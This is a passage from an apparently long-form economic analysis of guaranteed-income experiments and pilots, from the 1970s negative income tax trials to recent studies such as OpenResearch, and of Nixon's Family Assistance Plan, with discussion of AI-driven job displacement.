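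Many families also dropped out. In New Jersey, 28% did not finish, and in Winnipeg 36% failed to complete every survey. Families with generous plans had more to gain by staying, so those who remained in the treatment and control groups may not have been comparable. Economists who tested for this in Seattle–Denver disagreed about how much it mattered.

The short duration could bias the results in either direction. A worker who knows that the money will stop in three years has good reason to keep a steady job, so a permanent guarantee might reduce work more. But a mother who hoped to spend a year at home at some point would do best to take it while the experiment covered half of her lost wages, so the results might also overstate the effect of a permanent program.

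Husbands and wives on five-year plans responded more strongly than those on three-year plans. At the peak, husbands on five-year plans worked 13% less and wives 27% less. Single mothers showed no such difference between the plans. They responded more slowly than couples, and those on five-year plans were working 32% less by the fifth year. Stephens questioned whether the longer guarantee explains the difference for couples, since the job-training experiment ran at the same time. Burtless concluded that the results understate the long-run effect of a modest negative income tax by no more than a third.

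The way researchers assigned families to plans caused a further problem. Giving a high guarantee to a family with no earnings was very expensive, so to stretch the budget, researchers put fewer of the poorest families on the generous plans. Anyone who compares generous plans with meagre ones is therefore also comparing better-off families with poorer ones. Comparing families only with others in the same starting income band avoids this, but Seattle–Denver had seven bands, which the researchers divided further by race and type of family, leaving few families in each group.

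### New estimates from the old records

The Canadian economists Riddell and Riddell (2025) reexamined the original data on couples in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?* They first checked whether the paid and comparison groups were alike before payments began, and found that they were not in Gary and Seattle. Seattle enrolled its whole comparison group in December 1970 but enrolled half of the paid group only between August and October 1971. In the meantime, mass layoffs at Boeing had helped push local unemployment to 14%. Couples in the paid group were earning less than those in the comparison group before they received any payments.

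The researchers therefore set those two cities aside. For New Jersey, they restored families that the original analysis had left out. That analysis had used only the 693 of 1,357 couples who stayed married and missed no more than five of the twelve quarterly surveys. For Winnipeg, they added paper records that nobody had digitised, which increased the number of couples by 65%.

| Couples in | Change in women's hours a year | Change in men's hours a year |
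|---|---|---|
| Denver | −101 (21%) | −173 (10%) |
| Winnipeg | −144 (26%) | −123 (8%) |
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −86 (36%) | −35, too small to distinguish from zero |

The estimates for Winnipeg have changed the most. Supporters of basic income often cite the 1% and 3% reductions in work there as proof that people keep working. Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce those figures from the surviving data and found that the sample sizes behind them don't match the experiment's own records, so the old figures are no longer reliable. The new estimates still rely on what families told interviewers, and may overstate the reductions, especially for wives, if families hid earnings.

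Far more women have jobs now than in the 1970s, and their hours respond less to changes in pay and income, so the reductions in wives' hours found in the experiments are a poor guide to what would happen today. The reductions for husbands, mostly between 5% and 10%, are probably more useful.

### Forty years later

The Seattle–Denver payments may have affected people long after they ended. Price and Song (2017), in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, matched about half of the participants from families with several children to government earnings records up to 2013. Adults who received the payments worked about 12% fewer hours than the control group during the experiment, but the two groups had similar work and earnings in the two years after it. Over the following decades, the recipients earned an average of $1,800 (7%) less a year in 2013 dollars. Most of the gap opened between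 ages 50 and 60. Recipients were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits, though not significantly more likely to receive them.

Recipients went on to earn about $3 less over their lifetimes for each extra dollar the government had paid them. This loss is surprisingly large for a programme that lasted three or five years. Some may have saved part of the money and retired earlier, while others may have fallen behind in their careers. The *Online Appendix for "The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance"* (Price and Song, 2025) gives some support to the second explanation. Soon after the three-year payments ended, former recipients worked in occupations that required slightly less reasoning, mathematics and language, and their attitudes to work had hardly changed.

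The flawed enrolment in Seattle weakens this result, because 43% of the families in the study lived there. Price and Song adjust for earnings before the experiment, but a worker who lost a job at Boeing might have earned less for decades with or without the payments.

By contrast, the payments had no clear effect on the recipients' children's earnings, employment or disability claims. The results rule out an average change of more than $1,500 a year in the children's adult earnings, so the payments did not leave the next generation dependent on benefits or noticeably better off.

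### Dauphin, where the whole town was eligible

In the farming town of Dauphin, Manitoba, everyone could claim a guarantee if their income was low enough, whereas in the other experiments a recipient's neighbours and workmates mostly received nothing. Researchers could therefore study whether people find it easier to leave a job when others around them are doing the same, and whether employers have to raise wages when many workers have an alternative.

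David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner, in *Basic Income in a Small Town* (2017), compared Dauphin residents with people elsewhere in Manitoba. They found that participation in work fell by 11.3 percentage points. They attributed nearly 30% of the fall to living in a community where everyone was eligible, and the rest to individuals' own response to the guarantee. If they are right, experiments that pay scattered families miss part of the reduction in work.

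Such experiments also miss how employers respond. In *The Employer Response to the Guaranteed Annual Income* (2020), Calnitsky used a survey of local firms and found that wages in Dauphin rose, as one would expect when workers can be choosier about jobs. Higher wages would draw some people back to work.

In *The Town with No Poverty* (2011), Evelyn Forget found that hospital admissions fell by 8.5% relative to a comparison group of similar Manitobans, most noticeably for injuries and mental health problems. More teenagers also stayed on for their final year of school, which suggests that some of the young people who worked less were studying instead.

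All of these studies share the weakness that Dauphin was not chosen at random, and a single town can change for reasons unrelated to the experiment. The evidence on employers and community effects is valuable mainly because almost no other trial could produce any.

### Whether the payments broke up marriages

In *Income and Marital Events* (1977) and later papers, the sociologists Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported that payments in the Seattle and Denver experiments had raised the separation rate among both black and white couples by roughly 40% to 60%. The first results shocked many reformers, who had expected a negative income tax to keep families together because it would also pay the two-parent families that welfare mostly excluded.

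The researchers thought the money had two opposite effects on marriage. A higher income relieves strain, but a guarantee that a wife can take with her also makes it easier to leave a bad marriage. This could explain why the least generous plans, which differed little from ordinary welfare, seemed to break up the most marriages. A modest guarantee may have been enough to make leaving possible but not enough to reduce the strain of being poor. They also suggested that wives found the new payments less shameful than welfare and easier to understand.

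The economists Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker disputed the finding in *A Reanalysis of Marital Stability in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment*. They separated couples who received only the negative income tax from those who also took part in the training programme. They used data from the whole experiment and allowed for couples who dropped out or got back together. Drop-outs mattered because a wife who left her husband could keep her own guarantee if she kept answering surveys, while a wife in the comparison group had much less reason to stay in touch. Cain and Wissoker concluded that the negative income tax alone had no effect of practical or statistical importance.

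Hannan and Tuma defended their result in 1990, but the two sides never agreed. In 1993 Hum and Simpson thought that the effect on marriage had replaced the effect on work as the main controversy. They said early evidence from Manitoba suggested a moderate increase in separations.

Riddell and Riddell offer a simpler explanation for the original finding. With Seattle and Denver combined, the payments appear to raise the share of couples who separated at least once from about 25% to 29%. But nearly all the increase comes from Seattle, where it is 7 percentage points. The increase is 1.5 points in Denver, which could easily be chance, and close to zero in Winnipeg. The paid group in Seattle contained more couples who were already in financial trouble, so their marriages may have been at greater risk from the start.

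In Winnipeg, the payments even appear to have improved marriages. About two years into the experiment, women in the paid group were 17% more likely than those in the comparison group to be satisfied with their marriage and 27% more likely to be satisfied with their husband's help around the house. The gains for men were smaller. The payments could still have had a small effect on divorce, and some separations may have been good for the people involved. But the claim that a guaranteed income breaks up families on a large scale now has very little support.

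### Why the results looked both small and disqualifying

Hum and Simpson concluded that the experiments had found "few adverse effects" because work fell less than people had feared. Burtless used many of the same numbers but compared the fall in earnings with the money spent. By that measure the fall was large, and he thought the arithmetic for couples "especially melancholy".

According to *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (2024), the researchers had expected people to work somewhat less and were pleased that the reduction was so small. Many reporters, however, treated any reduction as decisive evidence against a negative income tax. Karl Widerquist collected examples of the coverage in *A Failure to Communicate* (2005), including the headline "Income Plan Linked to Less Work". Widerquist argues that the experiments showed that a guaranteed income is affordable, and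 that people's politics will shape how they judge its side effects. The researchers had failed to explain this to anyone outside their field.

Supporters had also made the negative income tax harder to defend by promoting it as a stronger incentive to work than welfare. Moffitt (1981), in *The negative income tax*, warned that the experiments gave little support to that claim. Even women who had previously been on welfare, with its much-criticised penalties on earnings, worked less under the new payments. After such promises, the reform was unlikely to survive evidence that it slightly reduced work, whatever it did for the incomes of the poor.

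## What recent pilots and permanent payments show about work

Most guaranteed-income trials since 2017 have paid people the same sum however much they earn, so they measure only the income effect. The most thorough American trial found that people worked about 5% less, a fall similar to that among husbands in the 1970s experiments. Trials in Finland, Germany and Kenya found no clear fall in work, and neither did the best-known studies of lasting payments in Alaska and Iran.

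These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the schemes differed greatly in how much they paid and to whom. Some also had too few participants to detect a 5% change.

### The OpenResearch study

Sam Altman expected AI to make some form of basic income necessary, and helped pay for a trial that the non-profit OpenResearch ran. OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*.

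From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people in and around Dallas and Chicago received $1,000 a month with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month to give them a reason to stay in touch. The organisers assigned people to the two groups at random. They promised only "$50 or more" in recruitment letters, so nobody in the control group had reason to expect $1,000. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of up to three times the poverty line. Those incomes averaged $29,900 in 2019, so the $1,000 payments raised them by about 40%. The organisers left out people in subsidised housing or on disability benefits, who might have lost that support.

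In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues measured the results with surveys, phone diaries and the earnings records that employers send to state unemployment insurance offices. About 96% of participants answered the final main survey, an exceptionally high rate for a study of this kind.

By the study's preferred measure, recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely than the control group to have a job. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less and earned about $1,800 (5.4%) a year less. The reduction in hours came mostly from people not working at all, and much less from people working shorter hours. Many low-paid jobs don't let workers choose their hours. Recipients' spells without work lasted 8.6 months on average, compared with 7.8 months in the control group.

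The estimated fall in employment was 2.3 percentage points in the surveys and 6.6 in the employers' records, and the study's preferred figure combines the two. Employers' records miss gig work and self-employment, so they would exaggerate the fall if recipients had moved into such work, but the surveys showed no sign that they had. The estimates have grown since the original version of the study, in which Vivalt and colleagues put the fall in employment at 2.0 percentage points and the loss of income at $1,500 a year. Some commentators still use the older employment figure.

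Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. Household income, excluding the payments, fell by about $3,200 a year. Recipients received $11,400 a year more than the control group, so their households ended up about $8,200 better off and lost 28 cents of earnings for each extra dollar. Couples in the Seattle–Denver experiment, whose payments also shrank as they earned more, lost 68 cents.

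Recipients still worked more during the trial than before it. When people enrolled, many of them during the first months of the pandemic, 58% had jobs. In the later surveys, about 72% of recipients and 74% of the control group did. The basic income advocate Santens argues in *Did Sam Altman's Basic Income Experiment Succeed or Fail?* that critics overlook this starting point. But the control group went through the same recovery, so the starting point doesn't explain why recipients worked less.

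### What recipients did with the time

Recipients in the OpenResearch study worked less and spent most of the extra time on leisure. The time they spent on childcare, job hunting and self-improvement hardly changed. Supporters of guaranteed income often say that people who work less will study, care for children, start businesses or hold out for better jobs, but the results give little support to any of these claims.

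Vivalt and colleagues asked 35 questions about the quality of people's jobs, from benefits to how managers treated them, and found no improvement. Hourly wages were 13 cents lower on average, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients were more likely to apply for jobs but sent fewer applications. They expressed more interest in starting a business, but few did so, and those businesses were small, such as a vending machine in a block of flats.

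Education may be a partial exception, since it appears to have increased slightly among recipients in their twenties, who reduced their work the most. The increase could be due to chance, and a three-year trial is too short to show whether it would benefit them later. Recipients above the poverty line also reduced their work more than those below it.

Physical health did not improve. Mental health and life satisfaction rose in the first year, then fell back to the control group's level. The share of recipients reporting a disability was 4.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 31%, although the gap had faded by the last survey. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that more visits to doctors may have led to more diagnoses. This is doubtful, because a companion paper quoted in The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?* found that recipients had no better access to medical care.

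Most of the money went on everyday spending, and recipients built up little or no wealth.

### What 30 American pilots add up to

American cities and charities have run many smaller pilots. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a study for the think tank AEI, counted 122 between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 30 assigned people at random and published results on employment.

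Across these 30 pilots, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But in the four that paid at least 500 people, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points. The other 26 must therefore have averaged a gain of about 1.4 points.

The average for all 30 pilots gives one with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 3,202. Half of the pilots paid 151 people or fewer. If 150 recipients and 175 people in a comparison group each have about a 50% chance of being in work, luck alone can easily make the groups' employment rates differ by 11 percentage points in either direction. The pilots' results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, and much of that spread is probably noise. On average, 37% of participants dropped out, which makes the estimates less precise and may bias them. At least one pilot counted unpaid care at home as employment.

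The four large pilots deserve more weight, but they have problems too. The Los Angeles pilot paid 3,202 people $1,000 a month for a year, then lost touch with 55% of its participants. In Chelsea, Massachusetts, 1,067 people received $400 a month for nine months, and the evaluators found no significant effect on employment or hours. In Compton, California, 695 households received an average of $450 a month for two years, and their other income fell moderately. The fourth large pilot was the OpenResearch study.

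Baby's First Years had fewer recipients but a strong design. It gave 400 low-income mothers $333 a month for about six years, starting soon after they gave birth, and compared them with 600 who received $20. The evaluators found no effect on the mothers' employment. But Vivalt and colleagues point out that its estimates imply roughly the same loss of earnings per dollar received as their own. Because the payment was a third as large and the study had fewer people, a similar response would be hard to distinguish from zero.

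Advocates often quote employment figures with no control group for comparison. The Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* reports that employment among participants rose from 37% to 66% in a Seattle pilot and from 49% to 63% in Saint Paul. People tend to join such schemes when their lives are going badly, and many would have found work anyway. In the OpenResearch study, employment rose by 16 percentage points in the control group, which received $50 a month.

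### Finland, Germany and Kenya

Finland's experiment, unlike the American pilots, did not make people richer while they were out of work. In 2017 and 2018 it paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people, in place of a benefit of the same size. They no longer had to look for a job, and they kept the €560 if they found one. Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen, in *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022), calculated that the share of pay lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits was 23 percentage points lower for a recipient who took a full-time job. Even so, recipients worked no more days in the first year than other unemployed people. In the second year they worked about six days more, but by then the government had tightened the rules for the unemployed, which affected the comparison group more.

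This result fits poorly with both the expectation of large gains from ending the penalty on taking a job and the belief that unemployed people look for work only because the benefit office makes them.

Germany's pilot was closer to the American ones. According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, about 140,000 private donors funded payments of €1,200 a month to 122 people for three years from spring 2021. Recipients were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had monthly incomes of €1,100 to €2,600. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether people had a job or changed jobs. A few more recipients appeared to work part-time, and slightly more enrolled in training. According to The Brussels Times' *Those receiving basic income do not work less*, about 90% of recipients worked, for an average of 40 hours a week, much like the control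 group.

This is good evidence that a basic income doesn't make people leave work in large numbers, but weaker evidence against a modest decline, although newspapers have reported it as proof that people don't work less. With so few recipients, a simple comparison of employment rates could be off by about 6 percentage points in either direction, so it could easily miss a fall as large as the one OpenResearch found. If the shift to part-time work was real, it would have reduced the German government's revenue by about €90 a month per recipient, or 7.5% of the payments.

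The improvement in mental health lasted much longer in Germany than in the United States. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues found in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* that the improvement in Germany was still present 18 months after the payments ended.

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly has paid every adult in 195 villages, more than 20,000 people. In 44 of the villages it promised each adult about $22.50 a month for 12 years. In 80 the payments lasted two years, and in 71 each adult received a lump sum of about $500. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues compared these villages with 100 that received nothing, in *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya* (2023). After about two years, people in the paid villages were working as much as people in the unpaid ones, but they had moved from working for wages to running their own small businesses. Businesses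 grew most where people had received a lump sum or a promise of 12 years' income.

### Alaska, Iran and lottery winners

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all of its residents an annual dividend from its oil fund, which came to $1,606 each in 2019. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier employment had resembled Alaska's. The dividend had no effect on the share of people in work, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think the dividend may lead people to work a little less, but that their spending makes up for this by creating jobs in shops and restaurants.

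Feinberg and Kuehn, whose 2018 estimates Corinth and Mayhew report, found that Alaskans did work less when their income rose. Their estimates imply that a 10% rise in income reduces work by about 1.5% among men and 1.8% among married women. Both studies may be right if individuals want to work slightly less but their spending adds jobs in the state as a whole.

In late 2010 Iran cut fuel and bread subsidies and began sending almost every household monthly cash to make up for the higher prices. The payments came to about 29% of the median household's income. Many Iranians believed that the payments had led the poor to stop working. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei tested this in *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (2018), using surveys that followed the same households over time. They found no overall fall in hours or employment, and some self-employed people worked more.

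Lotteries provide evidence about much larger sums. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), a study of Swedish winners by David Cesarini and colleagues, estimated that a lasting dollar of unearned income would reduce earnings by 17 cents for a 20-year-old and 4 cents for a 60-year-old. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (2024), by Mikhail Golosov and colleagues, found a much stronger response among American winners, who cut their earnings by 52 cents for each extra dollar.

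To compare a lottery prize with a monthly payment, economists have to decide how much of the prize counts as each year's income. They usually assume that winners spread it over the rest of their lives. If OpenResearch's recipients had done the same, they would have saved about 90% of the money and spent only about $95 a month more. The $1,800 fall in their annual income would then be $1.58 for each extra dollar spent, which is hard to believe. They actually spent the money as it came in, and on that basis income fell by 16 cents per dollar for the recipient and 28 cents for the household.

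| Payment | Who received it | Amount and length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, 2020–23 | 1,000 low-income Americans aged 21–40 | $1,000 a month for 3 years | Employment down 4.1 points, hours down about 4% |
| Four largest US pilots, including OpenResearch | 5,964 recipients | $400–1,000 a month for 9 months to 3 years | Employment down 3.2 points on average |
| 26 smaller US pilots | 100–402 recipients each | Mostly about $500 a month for 1–2 years | Employment up about 1.4 points on average, with wide errors |
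| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for 2 years, replacing a benefit | No clear change in the first year |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people living alone | €1,200 a month for 3 years | No clear change, perhaps more part-time work |
| Kenya, since 2018 | All adults in 195 villages | $22.50 a month for 2 or 12 years, or about $500 at once | No change in total, but more self-employment |
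| Alaska, since 1982 | Nearly every resident | $1,606 in 2019, permanent | Employment unchanged, part-time work up 1.8 points |
| Iran, from 2010 | Almost every household | 29% of median household income, no end date | No overall fall |
| Swedish lotteries | Winners | One-off prizes | Earnings down 4–17 cents per dollar |
| US lotteries | Winners | One-off prizes | Earnings down 52 cents per dollar |

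### Why the results differ

The size of the payments explains part of the pattern. Alaska's dividend is too small to live on, so few people could leave a job because of it. In Rwanda, *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* (2020) compared cash grants of several sizes with job training. Moderate grants led young people to do more productive work, while the largest grant had no clear effect. Someone with no savings may need cash for tools or stock to become self-employed, but once those needs are met, more money makes it easier to take time off.

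In rich countries, however, the size of the payment is a poor predictor of how much recipients cut back on work. Germany's payment was between 46% and 109% of recipients' existing income, a larger boost than OpenResearch's, and still had little visible effect on work. Corinth and Mayhew also found that pilots with larger payments relative to income did not reduce work more. Recipients' jobs may matter as much as the amount they receive. Most of the Germans were working full-time and would have risked their careers by quitting for three years of payments. Only 58% of OpenResearch's participants had a job when they enrolled, so many could work less by taking longer to find one.

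A permanent payment might reduce work more than a temporary one. The effects in OpenResearch's trial grew at first but shrank towards the end, when recipients were looking harder for work, as one would expect of people who knew the money would stop. In American data, lottery winners, who can keep their money for life, respond more strongly, though they also tend to have higher incomes before they win.

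The payments also differed in what they replaced. Finland's replaced a benefit, so people who stayed out of work got no extra money and there was no reason to expect them to work less. Iran's largely made up for higher prices, so the average household was not 29% better off. Neither result shows how people would respond to $12,000 a year on top of what they already receive.

Local demand also helps explain the results in Kenya and Alaska, where whole communities had more to spend. Dennis Egger and colleagues, in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), estimated that each dollar GiveDirectly sent to another part of rural Kenya raised local incomes by about $2.50. But that money came from donors abroad. A government that raised the money at home would take spending power from some residents to give to others, so it should expect a much smaller boost.

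### What a pilot cannot show

Recipients in a pilot don't pay the tax that would fund a national scheme. With the 20% tax used earlier to fund $12,000 for every adult, someone with an income of $33,300, about the average in OpenResearch's control group, would pay $6,660 and gain $5,340. That smaller gain would give them less reason to cut back on work than the full $12,000 would, but they would also lose another 20 cents of every extra dollar they earned. No recent pilot has tested that combination. Pilots that pay only low-income people also can't show how people who would pay more in new tax than they received would respond.

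Pilots also have almost no effect on wages and prices. If a warehouse worker in Dallas quits because of a $1,000 payment, the employer can hire one of the many local people who aren't in the trial. If everyone received the money and 4% of low-paid workers left at once, employers would have to raise pay (as they did in Dauphin), invest in machines or offer fewer services. Rents might also rise if every tenant had more to spend, an effect that wouldn't be noticeable with 1,000 recipients among millions of tenants.

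Attitudes to work change slowly, and mainly when other people's behaviour changes. A three-year trial that pays scattered individuals would miss the kind of community effect researchers reported in Dauphin, and any change in what teenagers expect of adult life.

The American pilots ran while jobs were plentiful, which leaves the most important gap in the evidence about automation. OpenResearch's main results come from 2022 and 2023, when US unemployment was around or below 4%. A recipient who quit could be fairly confident of finding another job. If jobs were scarce, people might hold on to the ones they had, so the payments would reduce work less. But those who lost a job might give up looking sooner because they would be less likely to find another. The pilots can't show which effect would be larger. Rural Kenya has long had too few paid jobs, and cash did not reduce work there, but many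 Kenyans could use it to start a shop or buy livestock. Someone whose job software now does may have no similar opportunity.

Pilots for people who have lost work to AI are only beginning. In March 2026 two non-profit groups began the AI Dividend, which pays $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. According to an article reproduced in BIEN's *The term “basic Income” in this article* (2026), the organisers started with $300,000 and hoped to persuade AI companies to contribute more. That sum covers 25 people for the year. BIEN objects to calling the scheme a basic income because it pays only selected workers. The payments may help those who receive them, but the scheme includes too few people to measure how such workers respond.

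Google has helped fund payments of about $1,300 a month for a year in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). The journalist Eli Tan followed some of the recipients. One, the mother of a toddler, attended community college and took in her own mother and sister after her grandfather died. Tan thought small pleasures, such as a meal out, had made the biggest difference to families. Such stories show how people use the money, but not whether they worked less than they would have without it.

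### Whether less work matters when fewer workers are needed

Suppose 100 people want jobs and employers need all of them. If four people stop working because of a guaranteed income, four jobs go unfilled and the economy produces less. Now suppose automation has cut the number of jobs to 90. If the guaranteed income lets the four workers who least want their jobs leave, four of the ten unemployed people can take their places. Output stays the same, and unemployment falls from ten to six.

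Leaving work by choice is also likely to do less harm than being laid off, since much of the damage from unemployment comes from losing a job against one's will. Vivalt and colleagues stress that recipients chose time off over extra income, which suggests that they valued the time highly. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* on BIEN's website, argues that the purpose of the payments is to replace lost purchasing power. If so, a 5% fall in hours is a minor side effect.

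However, the example holds only if the unemployed can do the jobs that others leave. A former insurance clerk can't immediately replace a nurse or an electrician. Even if automation puts many clerks out of work, payments that lead carers to quit will leave old people in care homes without help. Employers who have to raise pay to keep staff will also have more reason to automate.

Less work would also cost the government money, though the amount looks manageable. With a new 20% tax, the 28-cent fall in household earnings for each dollar paid out would reduce revenue by about 6 cents. Under a negative income tax with a 40% taper, the same fall would raise the net cost by about 11 cents. These estimates leave out the effect of the tax or taper itself, which would probably reduce work somewhat further.

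Young people are the hardest case to judge. OpenResearch found the largest reductions in work among people in their twenties, the same age group that firms are hiring less in occupations exposed to AI. A guaranteed income that keeps some young people out of work for longer could lower their earnings for decades if experienced workers remain valuable, but they lose little by working less now if machines are going to make work experience worthless. They have to choose how much to work without knowing which will happen.

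## How guaranteed income reached the White House and failed in the Senate, 1962–1972

The United States came closest to a national guaranteed income under Richard Nixon. Milton Friedman had devoted a few pages of *Capitalism and Freedom* to the negative income tax in 1962. In August 1969 Nixon proposed a version of it for families with children. The House of Representatives passed the proposal in 1970 and again in 1971, but it failed in the Senate both times.

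In the 1960s, a guaranteed income drew support from economists who wanted a simpler way to relieve poverty and from writers and activists who expected machines to end mass employment. The writers got much of the early attention, but the plan that reached the White House came from the economists' side.

### Two arguments for the same policy

Friedman, Robert Lampman and James Tobin disagreed about how generous the payments should be, but none of their plans depended on a forecast about jobs. From 1964 they had allies at the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Lyndon Johnson created to run the War on Poverty. Its economists recommended a negative income tax in 1965. Johnson did not adopt the proposal, but the office kept working on the idea and paid for the first experiment.

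Robert Theobald, a British economist working in New York, based his case for a guaranteed income on automation. In *Free Men and Free Markets* (1963) he proposed $1,000 a year for every adult and $600 for every child. His *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1964) described linked machines that a few people at computers could control. He thought these machines marked a break with the previous 150 years of industry.

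According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, Theobald prepared the best-known statement of this view with W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, a civil liberties foundation, and Gerard Piel, the publisher of Scientific American. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent the memorandum to Johnson that March with 26 signatures, including those of the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

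The committee argued that jobs both got goods produced and gave people the money to buy them. It expected cybernation to let output grow almost without limit while needing less and less labour, so jobs could no longer distribute the income. It therefore wanted the government to guarantee everyone "an adequate income as a matter of right". The memorandum did not specify an amount or a tax to pay for it.

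The committee drew its evidence from the sluggish economy of the early 1960s. Unemployment had stayed at 5.5% or higher, and the committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count of the unemployed. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. It expected no significant job creation in the private sector in the coming years if machines spread to services.

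The signatories also proposed public works, cheap housing and 100,000 more teachers a year to ease the transition. Theobald and the car worker James Boggs dissented from these proposals because they expected machines to do any new conventional jobs too.

A White House lawyer thanked the committee and pointed to the War on Poverty and a planned commission on technology. Life's *Own the Machine* (1964) called the proposal an "abrupt leap into socialism", but said worries about cybernation might foreshadow the voting issues of 1972 or 1984. A guaranteed income did become an election issue in 1972, though cybernation had little to do with it.

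### What the 1966 commission concluded

Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in August 1964. Its 14 members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the claim that paid work was becoming obsolete.

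The commissioners looked first at productivity, since a revolution in production should sharply raise output per hour. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2% a year since then. Excluding farming, the growth rate had risen only from 2% to 2.5%. The commissioners called the acceleration substantial but saw no sharp break.

The commissioners then separated two questions that the memorandum had treated as one. Technology did much to determine which workers lost their jobs, but total demand determined how many people were out of work and for how long. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," they wrote. To reduce unemployment, output has to grow faster than productivity and the labour force combined, allowing for any fall in average hours. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by only 2.4% a year, and the commissioners calculated that another 0.4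 percentage points a year would have stopped unemployment rising. After 1960 growth picked up to more than 4.5%, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965.

The commission still recommended a floor under family incomes. It asked Congress to give "serious study" to a negative income tax, naming Friedman, Lampman and Tobin, and reported that the proposals would cost from $2 billion to over $20 billion a year. But its reason was almost the opposite of Theobald's. It argued that some people could not earn a living whatever the state of technology, and that rising productivity had made it affordable to support them. "Our concern here is for economic progress, not fear of technological change," the commissioners wrote. For people who could work but could not find a job, they wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, starting with about 500,000 public jobs costing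 $2 billion.

The forecast of mass joblessness soon proved wrong. Private employers added more than 9 million jobs between 1964 and 1969, and unemployment fell to 3.5%. The Vietnam War helped, but most of the fall came before the bulk of the military build-up. The commission was also too confident that governments could keep demand high enough for full employment. Unemployment reached 9% in 1975, following an oil shock and a recession rather than a wave of automation.

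The memorandum's remark that discouraged workers were dropping out of the labour force has held up better. About 97% of men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work in 1964, compared with about 89% in the 2020s. Economists disagree about how much of that slow decline machines caused. Total employment more than doubled over the same period.

### What moved officials

By the late 1960s several groups were pressing for a guaranteed income, mostly to relieve poverty. Martin Luther King Jr. endorsed one in *Where Do We Go from Here* (1967) as the direct way to abolish poverty. He also took the automation argument seriously, and in a sermon days before his murder in 1968 he borrowed the memorandum's three revolutions, including "automation and cybernation". The National Welfare Rights Organization, a movement of welfare recipients, most of them Black mothers, demanded a guarantee high enough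 to live on.

In May 1968 more than 1,000 economists, including Tobin and Lampman, signed a statement asking Congress for a national system of income guarantees. The Kerner Commission, which Johnson appointed after the 1967 riots in Detroit, Newark and other cities, also recommended income supplements.

Johnson had meanwhile asked a commission under the railway executive Ben Heineman to study the subject. Its report, *Poverty Amid Plenty*, came out in November 1969 and recommended a nearly pure negative income tax. Every poor household would qualify, including single people and childless couples, and there would be no work requirement. A family of four with no other income would receive $2,400 a year, and the payment would fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income. Nixon had announced his own plan before the report appeared.

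Welfare itself troubled officials most. The number of people receiving it had risen from 5.8 million in 1960 to over 9 million in 1969, although unemployment was low for much of that time. In his *Special Message to the Congress on Reform of the Nation's Welfare System* (1969), Nixon complained that the rolls were rising, that the system gave fathers a financial reason to leave home, and that uneven payments drew poor families into city slums. He did not mention workers displaced by machines, and his only reference to automation was to the computers that would handle the payments.

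Fear of automation therefore had only an indirect influence. It led Congress to set up the 1966 commission, through which prominent business leaders and trade unionists backed the negative income tax. But Nixon's plan excluded workers without children, so lost jobs were probably not his government's main worry.

### How the Family Assistance Plan would have worked

Much of the plan came from officials who had worked on a negative income tax under Johnson. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat and Nixon's adviser on urban affairs, became the plan's main champion in the White House.

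It guaranteed $1,600 a year to a family of four with no other income. Zelleke (2019), in *Fifty Years Later, Reflecting on the Defeat of Nixon's Family Assistance Plan*, gives the underlying amounts as $500 for each adult and $300 for each child. A family could earn $720 a year, meant to cover the costs of going to work, before payments began to fall. Above that the taper was 50%:

payment = $1,600 − 0.5 × (earnings − $720)

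A father earning $2,000 would receive $960, for a total of $2,960. Payments would stop when earnings reached $3,920. The guarantee was only about 43% of the poverty line, although most recipients could also get food stamps.

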